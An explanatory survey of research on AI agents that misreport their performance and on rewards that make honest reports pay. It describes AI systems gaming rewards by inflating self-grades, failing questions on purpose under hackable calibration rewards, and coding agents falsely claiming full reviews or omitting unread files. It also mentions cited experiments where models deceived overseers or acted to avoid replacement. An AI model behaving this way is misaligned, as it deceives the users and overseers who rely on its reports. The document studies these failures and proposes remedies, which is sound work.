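# AI agents that misreport their own performance, and mechanisms that make honest reports pay

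## What it means for an agent to misreport its performance

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, usually language models with their own instructions and tools, that divide a job between them. No part of the system has all the information, so the parts rely on the agents' self-reports. A self-report is an agent's statement about its own ability, confidence, cost or completed work. For example, an agent may attach a confidence to an answer, grade its own draft, estimate how well it could do a task, or summarize its finished work. Many systems use self-reports to decide which agents get rewards and assignments, and in those systems an agent that overstates can do better than one that does not.

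Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated procurement office that works this way. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns parts of a job to other agents, needs a software contract worth $180,000 a year reviewed within twelve hours. It asks a legal specialist, a commercial specialist and a generalist how capable they are of doing the review, then chooses one based on their unchecked answers. Only the legal specialist can look up company policy, and the contract has a clause on where the supplier may handle data that breaks this policy. An agent can't establish the breach from the contract alone. The orchestrator passed over the legal specialist in 149 of 240 runs, which used ten different models in the roles.

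Boasting by the other two agents cannot account for all 149 cases, because the experimenters had instructed the legal agent to hedge and to quote a wait of several days, and had put the orchestrator under deadline pressure. The experiment still shows how much can depend on a few unverified sentences. Relying on such sentences is also ordinary practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for builders, equates bidding for tasks with self-assessment, and warns that language models often overestimate what they can do.

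This section uses some terms from economics. The principal is the person, program or agent that assigns the work and uses the reports. The router is the component that decides which agent gets a task; in the procurement office, the orchestrator is both principal and router. An agent's private belief is its own estimate of its chance of success, which the principal cannot see. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses *q* for the belief, *r* for the report and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. "Belief" need not imply an inner life, since in the paper's experiments it is the confidence a model states before any payoff is involved.

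An agent misreports when its report differs from what it believes or from what its record shows. It makes sense to compare a claim about finished work with the record, since a log can show whether the tests ran, and to compare a stated probability with the agent's belief.

### Reward and selection

A self-report can set the agent's reward. If a model in training grades its own answers and the grade counts toward its reward, a higher grade increases that reward regardless of the answer's quality. A self-report can also determine whether a router selects the agent for a task, a turn to speak or a share of the final decision.

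The two channels reward exaggeration differently. When the report feeds directly into the reward, each bit of exaggeration raises the reward a little. When agents are selected by their reports, exaggeration helps only if it lifts a report above a rival's, and the size of the lead doesn't matter. A report of 0.70 that beats 0.69 wins as much as 0.99 would. An agent just below the cutoff can therefore change the outcome with a small exaggeration, while one far below it may gain nothing from a moderate one. Economists would call what an agent gains from being chosen, apart from any reward for accuracy, a selection benefit. Zhou and colleagues made selection depend on stated confidence and found that language models do respond to this benefit.

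Selection also limits what the principal can learn, because an agent that does not get the task produces no result to check. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows that, for this reason, an agent that expects to fail can sometimes protect its reputation by understating its chances so that it is not chosen. Overstatement is the more common worry, and it has more than one cause.

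### Where overstatement comes from

The simplest cause of misreporting is a stated payoff. An agent's instructions list what different reports will earn, and it gives the one that earns most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five commercial models in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. Each model chose from a menu of reports about which parts of a question had influenced its answer. The menu included a truthful report, one that denied all influence and one that exaggerated it. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of every option, the models almost always switched between denial and truth as the checking rule changed. When the prompt only described the rule and the models had to calculate the payoffs themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest payoff. A model's failure to exploit a payment rule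 is therefore weak grounds for trusting the rule, because the model may not have calculated what the rule rewards.

Training can also lead an agent to misreport, even when the prompt offers no payoff for it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before high reward, so if inflated reports received higher reward during training, the trained model will tend to inflate its reports too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on text versions of some classic safety puzzles. Before training, the models already scored well on the visible reward but poorly on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, and training on the visible reward widened the gap.

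A log full of inflated self-grades is evidence that a model misreports its performance, but it doesn't establish the motive. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to an earlier essay on AI motivations, points out that a model that seeks reward, a model that seeks power later and a model with a bundle of unreflective habits can all behave alike in training, but may behave very differently in a new setting.

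Reports can also be wrong through honest error. Suppose three agents each have a 0.6 chance of success at a task, and their sincere estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. These estimates are right on average, but a router that picks the agent with the highest estimate will choose the one that overestimated. Over many tasks, the agents it chooses will succeed less often than they predicted, even though each reported what it believed.

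Misreported confidence does more harm if weaker agents also tend to be more confident. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied a common design in which the most confident agent speaks next. On olympiad mathematics, agents built from one open model stated 79% confidence on average but were right 52% of the time, even though high confidence earned them only the next turn. In two settings with a different model, choosing the answer with the highest confidence did 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than choosing a valid answer at random.

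Reward hacking means scoring highly on the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted that reward to measure. It need not involve breaking any rule; *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as written. An inflated self-grade that raises a reward qualifies, whether the agent read about the payoff or picked up the habit in training. An inflated bid also qualifies if the agent earns credit for winning and the principal meant that credit for the agent best suited to the task. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) extends the idea to deployed agents, treating the prompt as the reward and the user's unstated intention as what it is meant to capture.

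Misreporting is reward hacking only when the agent has a measured reward and that reward diverges from its purpose. An agent that boasts isn't hacking anything if its principal asked for a sales pitch and rewards a good one. Nor is a model that sounds too sure because it learned from confident human prose, unless some reward rose with the confidence. Honest error doesn't count either, since the problem there is that the router picks the highest number. That can change over time if winning bids feed back into training or the agents can see which bids win, because selection then begins to reinforce high reports. Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat a single overconfident bid as a bad input to routing, and reserve "gaming" for reports that rise over repeated rounds and attract more of the work while measured performance stays flat.

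### Miscalibration

An agent is miscalibrated when its stated probabilities do not match how often it succeeds. If it states a 0.8 probability of success on each of a hundred tasks and completes sixty, it is miscalibrated, whether or not it gained from the error.

We can't tell from the log of those hundred tasks whether the agent also misreported. It may have mistakenly believed its chance of success was 0.8, or it may have correctly believed it was 0.6 and added 0.2 to get the work. An agent can also misreport and look perfectly calibrated. If an overconfident agent believes 0.8 but lowers its report to 0.6, the report will match its record exactly.

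Arghal and colleagues used a game to separate mistaken self-assessment from overstatement driven by incentives. In the game, a user either does a task herself or pays a fee to delegate it to an AI agent, which collects the fee whether it succeeds or fails. They first told a language model its true chance of success on each task, which removed any error of self-knowledge, and let it choose between a high and a low confidence signal. It sent the high signal on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it judge its own chances. Outside the game, its mean confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726. Inside the game, the gap doubled from 0.096 to 0.192, so about half of the overstatement was already present without a fee.

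The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A steady bias can be corrected statistically. Jiang and colleagues fitted a correction curve to part of their data and applied it to the rest, and the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.278 to 0.008. Such a correction works only if agents keep reporting as before, and an agent that gains from being selected has a reason to raise its reports again once the router starts discounting them. A correction also can't restore information that the reports no longer carry. In the game of Arghal and colleagues, the difference in mean confidence between the model's right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

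### Paying for accuracy

A principal who cannot see beliefs can still choose what to pay for reports. A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability reports whose expected value is highest when the agent reports its belief. The best-known example uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. As a reward it becomes

1 − (*r* − *y*)²

Take an agent that believes it has a 0.6 chance of success. If it reports 0.6, it earns 0.84 when it succeeds and 0.64 when it fails, which comes to 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 in expectation. If it reports 0.9, it earns 0.99 on success but only 0.19 on failure, and the expectation drops to 0.67. Reporting 0.3 also yields 0.67. In general the expected reward is

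1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *q*. The penalty for a misreport is the square of its distance from the agent's belief.

The squaring is essential. If the principal charged the plain distance instead and paid 1 − |*r* − *y*|, the same agent would expect 0.52 from reporting 0.6 and 0.60 from reporting 1, giving it a reason to claim certainty.

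Economists call a rule incentive-compatible when an agent does best under it by reporting truthfully. Such rules help when the agent knows something the principal needs but cannot observe. Under the Brier reward, the principal does not have to observe the agent's belief, because the agent does best by reporting the probability it believes, whether that is 0.6 or 0.9. An honest report can still be wrong, since an agent that mistakenly believes the probability is 0.8 expects to do best by reporting 0.8. However, repeated training on the Brier reward can also push the agent's estimates towards the truth.

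The guarantee also assumes that the agent gains nothing beyond its score. In the example, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 lowers the agent's expected score by 0.09. If reporting 0.9 ensures that the agent is selected, and selection is worth more than 0.09 in the same units, the agent does better by exaggerating. If a report of 0.65 would be enough, the agent loses only 0.0025.

### Principals and agents

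Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that these are principal-agent problems, which economics already has tools to address. Such a problem arises when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that knows more and wants something different. The agent may know something the principal doesn't before the deal, such as a used car's defects (hidden information), or do something the principal can't observe after it, such as putting in less effort at a job (hidden action). Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets.

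Rauba and colleagues argue that subagents, the agents that each do one part of a job and report back, hold some relevant information that the supervising agent lacks. Subagents receive prompts, tool results and documents that the supervisor does not, and giving the supervisor every intermediate step would overload its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and defeat the point of delegating. Rauba and colleagues grant that this gap does no harm as long as incentives are aligned and reports are truthful, so their argument also requires a conflict of goals. As evidence for such a conflict, they cite experiments in which language models deceived their overseers or acted to avoid replacement.

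They propose changing the agent's incentives, as an employer does with a bonus. In their example, a mine yields $2,000 in a good period and $500 in a bad one, and hard work raises the chance of a good period from one third to two thirds. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works, so under a flat wage the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good period makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

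An obvious objection, which Rauba and colleagues do not answer, is that it is hard to see whose interests could conflict in a multi-agent system. A miner has interests outside the mine, but the agents often run on a single model and belong to a single company, and none of them keeps what it earns. In the procurement office, for example, one model plays the orchestrator, the three reviewers and the officer who approves the result.

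Two copies of a model can have separate interests, in the sense the theory needs, if they receive separate rewards. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) defines an agent's individual payoff as the reward signal that training or a runtime scoring function assigns to it, and that signal can differ between copies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AI systems that pursue reward or something close to it, applies similar reasoning to a single model. If training rewards the model separately for checking its own work, it has a different goal when checking than when doing the work, even though the same weights produce both. On this view, a reward-seeking model would have little reason to cover up for another copy of itself.

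This reply seems right, but it means the principal-agent view applies only where the agent's interests conflict with the owner's. There may be no conflict if every agent shares one reward for the final result and neither the prompts nor past training favour a high self-report. When there is a conflict, the owner often created it and can remove it by rewriting a prompt or a reward, which few employers can do with their staff. The argument also doesn't need the scheming experiments that Rauba and colleagues rely on, because a reward that rises with an agent's self-grade creates a conflict even if the agent has no drive for self-preservation.

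The theory fits honest error least well. Ma and colleagues compared each reviewer's bid with its measured ability. The generalist, whose instructions gave it a motive to win work, was almost exactly calibrated, while the commercial specialist, included as an honest distractor, overclaimed the most, by 0.148 on average. It is not clear that a better bonus would have helped, because the principal's problem was that it had never tested the reviewers.

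## Models trained on the grades they give themselves

To check a model's answers, someone has to write reference answers, pay graders or build an automatic test. Many training methods avoid some of this work by having the model assess its own answers. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes its own drafts, and developers use the critiques to produce training data. If the grade a model gives itself also sets its reward, the model can increase that reward by writing better answers or simply by giving itself higher grades.

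Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested how far language models trained on their own grades learn to inflate them. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent controls the measurement itself. In most reward hacking, the measurement works as built but captures the designers' aim badly. Self-grading is a mild case of wireheading, since the designers ask for the grade and the model doesn't have to break into anything. But a better grading rubric would not help, because the model can ignore any rubric and give itself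 full marks.

The problem is older than language models. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on Eurisko, a program that invented its own heuristics (rules of thumb) and scored each one with a number called Worth. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first new heuristics quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, and that at first nobody could see why. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. It did nothing useful, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account based on interviews with Lenat. The cheat arose without anyone designing it, because Eurisko generated variants and kept those with high scores. Safeguards were hard to build because the heuristics could alter any code in the program, including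 a safeguard. Lenat eventually protected a small core of the code from changes by the rest of the program.

### Why full marks beat honest grades

Africa and Ting prove that a model paid by its own grades does best by always awarding the maximum. In their setting, the model produces an answer and a grade between 0 and 1 at every step, and the grade is the reward. Later rewards count for less by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. A model that reports 1 at every step therefore collects

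1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no policy can collect more. Now suppose the model grades one answer honestly and behaves optimally from then on. If its honest grades average at most *h*, with *h* below 1 because the model makes mistakes, it collects at most

*h* + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − *h*. One honest grade lowers the model's reward by that much and doesn't raise its later reward, because the model can give itself full marks at every step whatever it did before.

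The result follows almost immediately from using the grade as the reward, but the algebra shows when the pressure to misreport is greatest. The reward a model loses by grading itself honestly, 1 − *h*, is small if it gets almost everything right and large if it usually fails. A brilliant answer and nonsense also earn the same reward if the model gives them the same grade, so training doesn't push the model to improve its answers or even preserve their quality.

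A proof about the best policy doesn't show that training will find it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives some evidence from much simpler agents, trained to solve a small puzzle with a key and a door. They solved it in 71 of 80 training runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they also had an action that tampered with their reward. On another puzzle where tampering was possible, the experimenters had expected 6 of 20 runs to succeed, but none did.

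### What happened when the grade was the reward

Africa and Ting compared three conditions to isolate the effect of the reward in language models. In Control, the model only answered, and its reward was an external score of the answer. In Honest, the model also graded itself, but its reward was still the external score. In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was its reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the model's grade determined its reward.

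The experiments trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on single-digit arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on summarizing news articles in one sentence. Training used REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an output more likely when its reward is above a running average and less likely when it is below. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

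On summarization, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external reward. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summarization and about 0.20 on sentiment. Africa and Ting suspect that ambiguous tasks lead to more inflation because honest work earns reward less reliably on them.

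In the Honest condition, where the grade earned no reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summarization, though it was close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. Africa and Ting read the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence, but some of it may come from a mismatch of scales. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference, so a good summary in different words can score low even when the model is right to grade it highly. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both used the same scale. Rewarding the grade raised inflation by about 0.37, partly because the grades rose and partly because the summaries got worse.

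Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Perhaps it could already add single digits and 500 rounds did not destroy the skill. This seems simpler than Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat correct answers and high grades as two sources of reward, since Selfgrade did not reward correct answers.

The experiment used small models on easy tasks, and the models could cheat only by writing a higher number. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might not cheat, or might cheat more subtly. They also warn that even with the grade removed from the reward, a model that understands how people use its grades might still inflate them, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it. Their experiment could not detect this.

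### Larger models and more convincing errors

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on their own verdicts. Each model wrote four answers to each grade-school mathematics question, then judged each answer right or wrong without a reference answer. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A separate check, not used in training, compared the answers with the true ones. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

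This inflation occurred even when the judge stayed the same. Zhou used the original, untrained model as a fixed judge, and it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing. They also misled judges from other model families, and a panel of judges from three families still accepted more than half of them, even though all three had to agree.

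The model's accuracy was low partly because Zhou chose prompts that stopped it from reasoning before it answered. This affects how widely the result applies, because a judge's pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap between that rate and the true accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. When Zhou let the model reason, it started with 84% of its answers right, and the gap after training was only 0.086. In a repeat with Google's Gemma-3-12B, only three of five training runs showed inflation.

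Zhou's remedy, which needs no reference answers, is to make the judge write its own solution before comparing it with the candidate answer. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its solution first, it accepted 1.2%. In a further test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and its verdict became the training reward. It accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. However, the judge could reason at length, unlike the model that wrote the answers, and it solved 93% of these problems. On programming problems, a weak judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did worse when it had to write one first. The remedy therefore depends on a judge that can do the task, and self-grading is most dangerous on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

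The judge can also change during training. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turned each instruction into a checklist and rewarded a model for the share of items it judged it had satisfied. Because the same weights produced and judged the answers, an update could raise the reward by making the judge more permissive. They call the end point "always-yes collapse". Without safeguards, the model's score on an instruction-following test with rule-based checks fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. They stabilized training by teaching the judge from correctly labelled examples and penalizing blanket approval.

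A stronger system had a similar weakness before its developers trained against it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. During development, when the developers asked the model to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

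Shao and colleagues solved this by keeping the self-grade but rewarding its agreement with the verifier, which they had first trained on experts' scores. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. If the written analysis is sound, a worthless proof earns 0.24 when the model marks it as worthless and nothing when the model claims full marks. A perfect proof that the model marks as perfect earns 1. After training, the self-grades became useful for selecting proofs. When they were used to choose the best of 32 attempts at a problem, the chosen proofs scored well above the average attempt.

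This reward measures closeness by absolute distance, so it favours extreme reports, as the rule 1 − |*r* − *y*| does. That may be acceptable when the model reports a grade rather than a probability, but it would be a poor way to measure the model's confidence.

### Failing on purpose to be well calibrated

A principal who can independently check a model's answers can learn how sure the model is by rewarding it for stating accurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach because the usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives full credit to lucky guesses and leaves models overconfident. The obvious addition is a penalty equal to the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and that 1 or 0. If this penalty were the only training signal, a model could avoid it entirely by giving answers it knows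 are wrong and stating zero confidence.

Let *p* be the model's chance of answering correctly, and suppose it honestly states *p* as its confidence. If the reward is minus the Brier score, the model loses (1 − *p*)² when it is right and *p*² when it is wrong, so it expects

−*p*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *p*)*p*² = −*p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.6 this comes to −0.24. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 scores 0, which is better than an honest attempt, because its report is perfectly accurate. The Brier score still induces truthful reports, but it gives a model no reason to prefer answering well over answering badly on purpose, and a model that writes its own answers can do either.

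Damani and colleagues add 1 for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

which rises with *p*. An honest attempt at *p* = 0.6 now earns 0.36, while deliberate failure still earns 0. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Its accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% under the usual reward, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On other kinds of questions the gap was 0.21, better than the 0.46 of the usually trained model but far from calibrated.

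A similar loophole appears when a single model learns both to write solutions and to judge them. *V_1* (2026) notes that obviously wrong solutions are easy to mark as wrong, so a model that writes them earns high reward for judging. Its training method closes the loophole by rewarding judgments only on pairs that include at least one correct solution.

### Rewards that leave no reason to fail

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which reward schemes have this flaw. An answer with stated confidence *c* earns *f*(*c*) if it is correct and *g*(*c*) if it is wrong. A reward scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions.

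- Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- The model expects the most when it states its true chance of success.
- The expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of success.

The strict version requires all of this to hold without ties. The weak version allows ties, so it includes the plain reward of 1 or 0, which doesn't depend on confidence.

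The last condition rules out deliberate failure. A model can always lower its chance of success by mixing gibberish into its answers, and it would have a reason to do this if a lower chance ever brought a higher expected reward. Tan and colleagues show that, once honest reports are optimal, the expected reward changes with *p* at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), which is the difference between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer at the same stated confidence. Since *f* rises and *g* falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. A reward that meets the first two conditions therefore also meets the last if, at zero confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

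The Brier term alone fails the check, because a correct answer at zero confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. Adding 1 for a correct answer brings both to 0, which just passes. If the designers double the weight of the Brier term but still add 1, the correct answer scores −1 again. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails with any fixed bonus, because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Designers can fix this by giving the logarithmic score a small enough weight and preventing the model from stating extreme confidence values.

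Doubling the Brier term changes the expected reward of an honest attempt to *p*(2*p* − 1), which is positive above *p* = 0.5 and negative below it. A model then gains by trying the questions it will probably get right and failing the rest on purpose. Developers might miss this if they looked only at overall accuracy, which could still rise during training.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on several small models. The table gives the accuracy of one, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on questions after they randomly removed some of the source passages. Harder questions lacked more of the passages needed to answer them.

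| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, confidence ignored | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| 1 if correct, minus the Brier score | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| 1 if correct, minus twice the Brier score | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| 1 if correct, plus the logarithmic score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Minus the Brier score only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With the doubled Brier term, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, the selective failure the theory predicts. Some trained models gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same reward cut accuracy from between 0.39 and 0.53 to almost zero. Admitting ignorance may be sensible when the necessary passage is missing, but missing passages cannot explain the drop on the mathematics problems.

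The incentive did not always produce the behaviour. On another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term barely changed accuracy, even on the hard questions, where the model was right only about a third of the time and could have gained reward by failing. Damani and colleagues had also tried hackable rewards but did not show clear hacking on realistic data. Tan and colleagues leave open when models learn to exploit the loophole, so a training run without hacking is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

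Passing the check does not guarantee good learning either. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, the expected reward is *p*², which is nearly flat when the chance of success, *p*, is small. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under the plain reward for correctness, so hard questions give only a weak training signal. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, describes a related problem in which the rewards for correct and wrong answers overlap. It separates them by a fixed margin, so that a correct answer earns at least 1, even at zero confidence, and a wrong one earns at most 0.

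Some non-hackable rewards penalize overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, which might suit a principal who mainly fears overstatement. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, such rewards generally produced less overconfident models, but the most cautious reward also lowered accuracy. Under that reward, Qwen 2.5 correctly answered 33% of the easier questions in the difficult mathematics set, compared with 53% when the reward depended only on correctness.

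## Coding agents that report work they did not do

Coding agents edit files and run commands for a user, then write a message about what they did. This self-report is looser than a numerical grade. Users rarely follow every step, so they often rely on the message when deciding whether to accept the work. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator relies on similar messages from its subagents.

The software that runs a coding agent keeps a transcript of every command and its output. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used such transcripts to build OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents describe their work accurately. An agent overclaims if it claims in its final report to have done work that the transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying this definition does not require judging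 whether the agent meant to deceive or whether its work was good.

### Comparing the report with the transcript

OverclaimBench consists of five review jobs. Agents audit the security of a billing service, look for weaknesses in an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job and recorded which lines an agent must read to find them. The files for each job fit into the context window of every commercial model in the test, so these models had room to read them all. The prompts ask agents to say how they scoped the review and do not pressure them to exaggerate.

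Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

A script counts a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. If any file is untouched, a language model compares the list of untouched files with the agent's report and labels the report. The label is "explicit overclaim" if the agent claims to have read everything, "omission" if it doesn't mention the untouched files, and "admission" if it discloses them. Smyth and colleagues call the first two misleading. When they repeated each of these judgments eight times, all eight agreed in 91% of cases.

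Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the omission, so 80.4% were misleading. This rate ranged from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full.

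The omissions are more open to dispute. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A reviewer can reasonably search a large project without reading all of it, and some readers would not take the sentence to mean that the agent had opened every module. This objection doesn't apply to the explicit overclaims. The rule for counting a file as touched is also generous to the agents, since in 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

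Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Most of this difference probably comes from how much the agents read, since they reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof job, where defects were hard to spot. Honest reports therefore did not indicate better reviews, but an admitted gap gave the user a reason to look again.

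### What happens when subagents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues tested delegation separately on six of the models. In 600 runs, the agent had to give substantial parts of the job to subagents, and in another 600 it had to do everything itself. The script counted a file as touched if the main agent or a subagent had read from it.

| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
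| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete, explicitly claimed to be complete | 207 | 98 |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 66 | 12 |

Delegation helped the user overall. The reviews found more defects, and misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so the user was less likely to learn when a review was incomplete.

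The fall in admissions does not establish that delegation makes an agent less honest. Subagents completed many reviews that a single agent would have left unfinished, and the remaining gaps may have been smaller and easier to overlook. Claude Opus 5, for example, had only six incomplete reviews with subagents. The GPT models almost never admitted a gap with or without subagents, so nearly all of the fall came from the Claude models.

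The experiment measured only the accuracy of the final report, so it can't show where the information about unread files was lost. It could be lost without any agent inventing anything. Suppose an orchestrator gives a subagent 40 files. The subagent opens 33, finds two bugs and reports that it reviewed the folder and found two bugs. Its transcript shows that it skipped seven files, but the orchestrator receives only the short report, combines it with reports from other subagents, and tells the user that the team reviewed the whole project. That claim is false, but the orchestrator received nothing that contradicts it.

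Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In one complete review, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents and then checked every serious finding against the source code. However, checking findings does not reveal files that no agent opened. To identify those, the orchestrator needs a list of the files each subagent read, preferably taken from the tool records instead of the subagent's report.

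An agent's final report can also leave out uncertainty expressed earlier in its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to find out why an audio program produced no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated that the component's output carried no audio data and caused the silence. None of the agent's tests had isolated that component as the cause.

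In some tasks, the principal does not have to rely on such reports. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents logged finished work in a shared database, but they also had to submit every proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and a grader checked the submissions. A helper could not get a statement accepted just by claiming to have proved it. A file review has no equivalent test, because a list of bugs looks the same whether or not the agent read the other files.

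### What short summaries leave out

A report can omit most of the work without being false. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with action logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims.

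Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a report covering every action would be as long as the log, and that their result does not show that reports are wrong about outcomes. Omissions were also weakly related to whether developers kept the agent's code. In sessions where developers later changed or removed it, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

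More worryingly, the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more the sequence of actions in their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. The measure is coarse, since it reduces all work to six types of action and most reports contain few claims. But if the pattern holds for subagents, an orchestrator would be most likely to read that the work went as planned when it had not.

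In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much readers miss when they see only an agent's reports. They wrote questions about what happened during 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts failed and what risks remained. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly. A separate model answered 92.7% correctly when it read the full record, but only 52.0% when it read just the reports. In one case, an agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error for some users, but its progress reports did not convey this.

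More than half of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding the evidence for a missing fact helped the reader answer questions about it, but merely mentioning the fact did not. An orchestrator could recover much of the lost information by questioning a subagent before closing its session, but it would have to know what to ask.

### Why the rates differ so much

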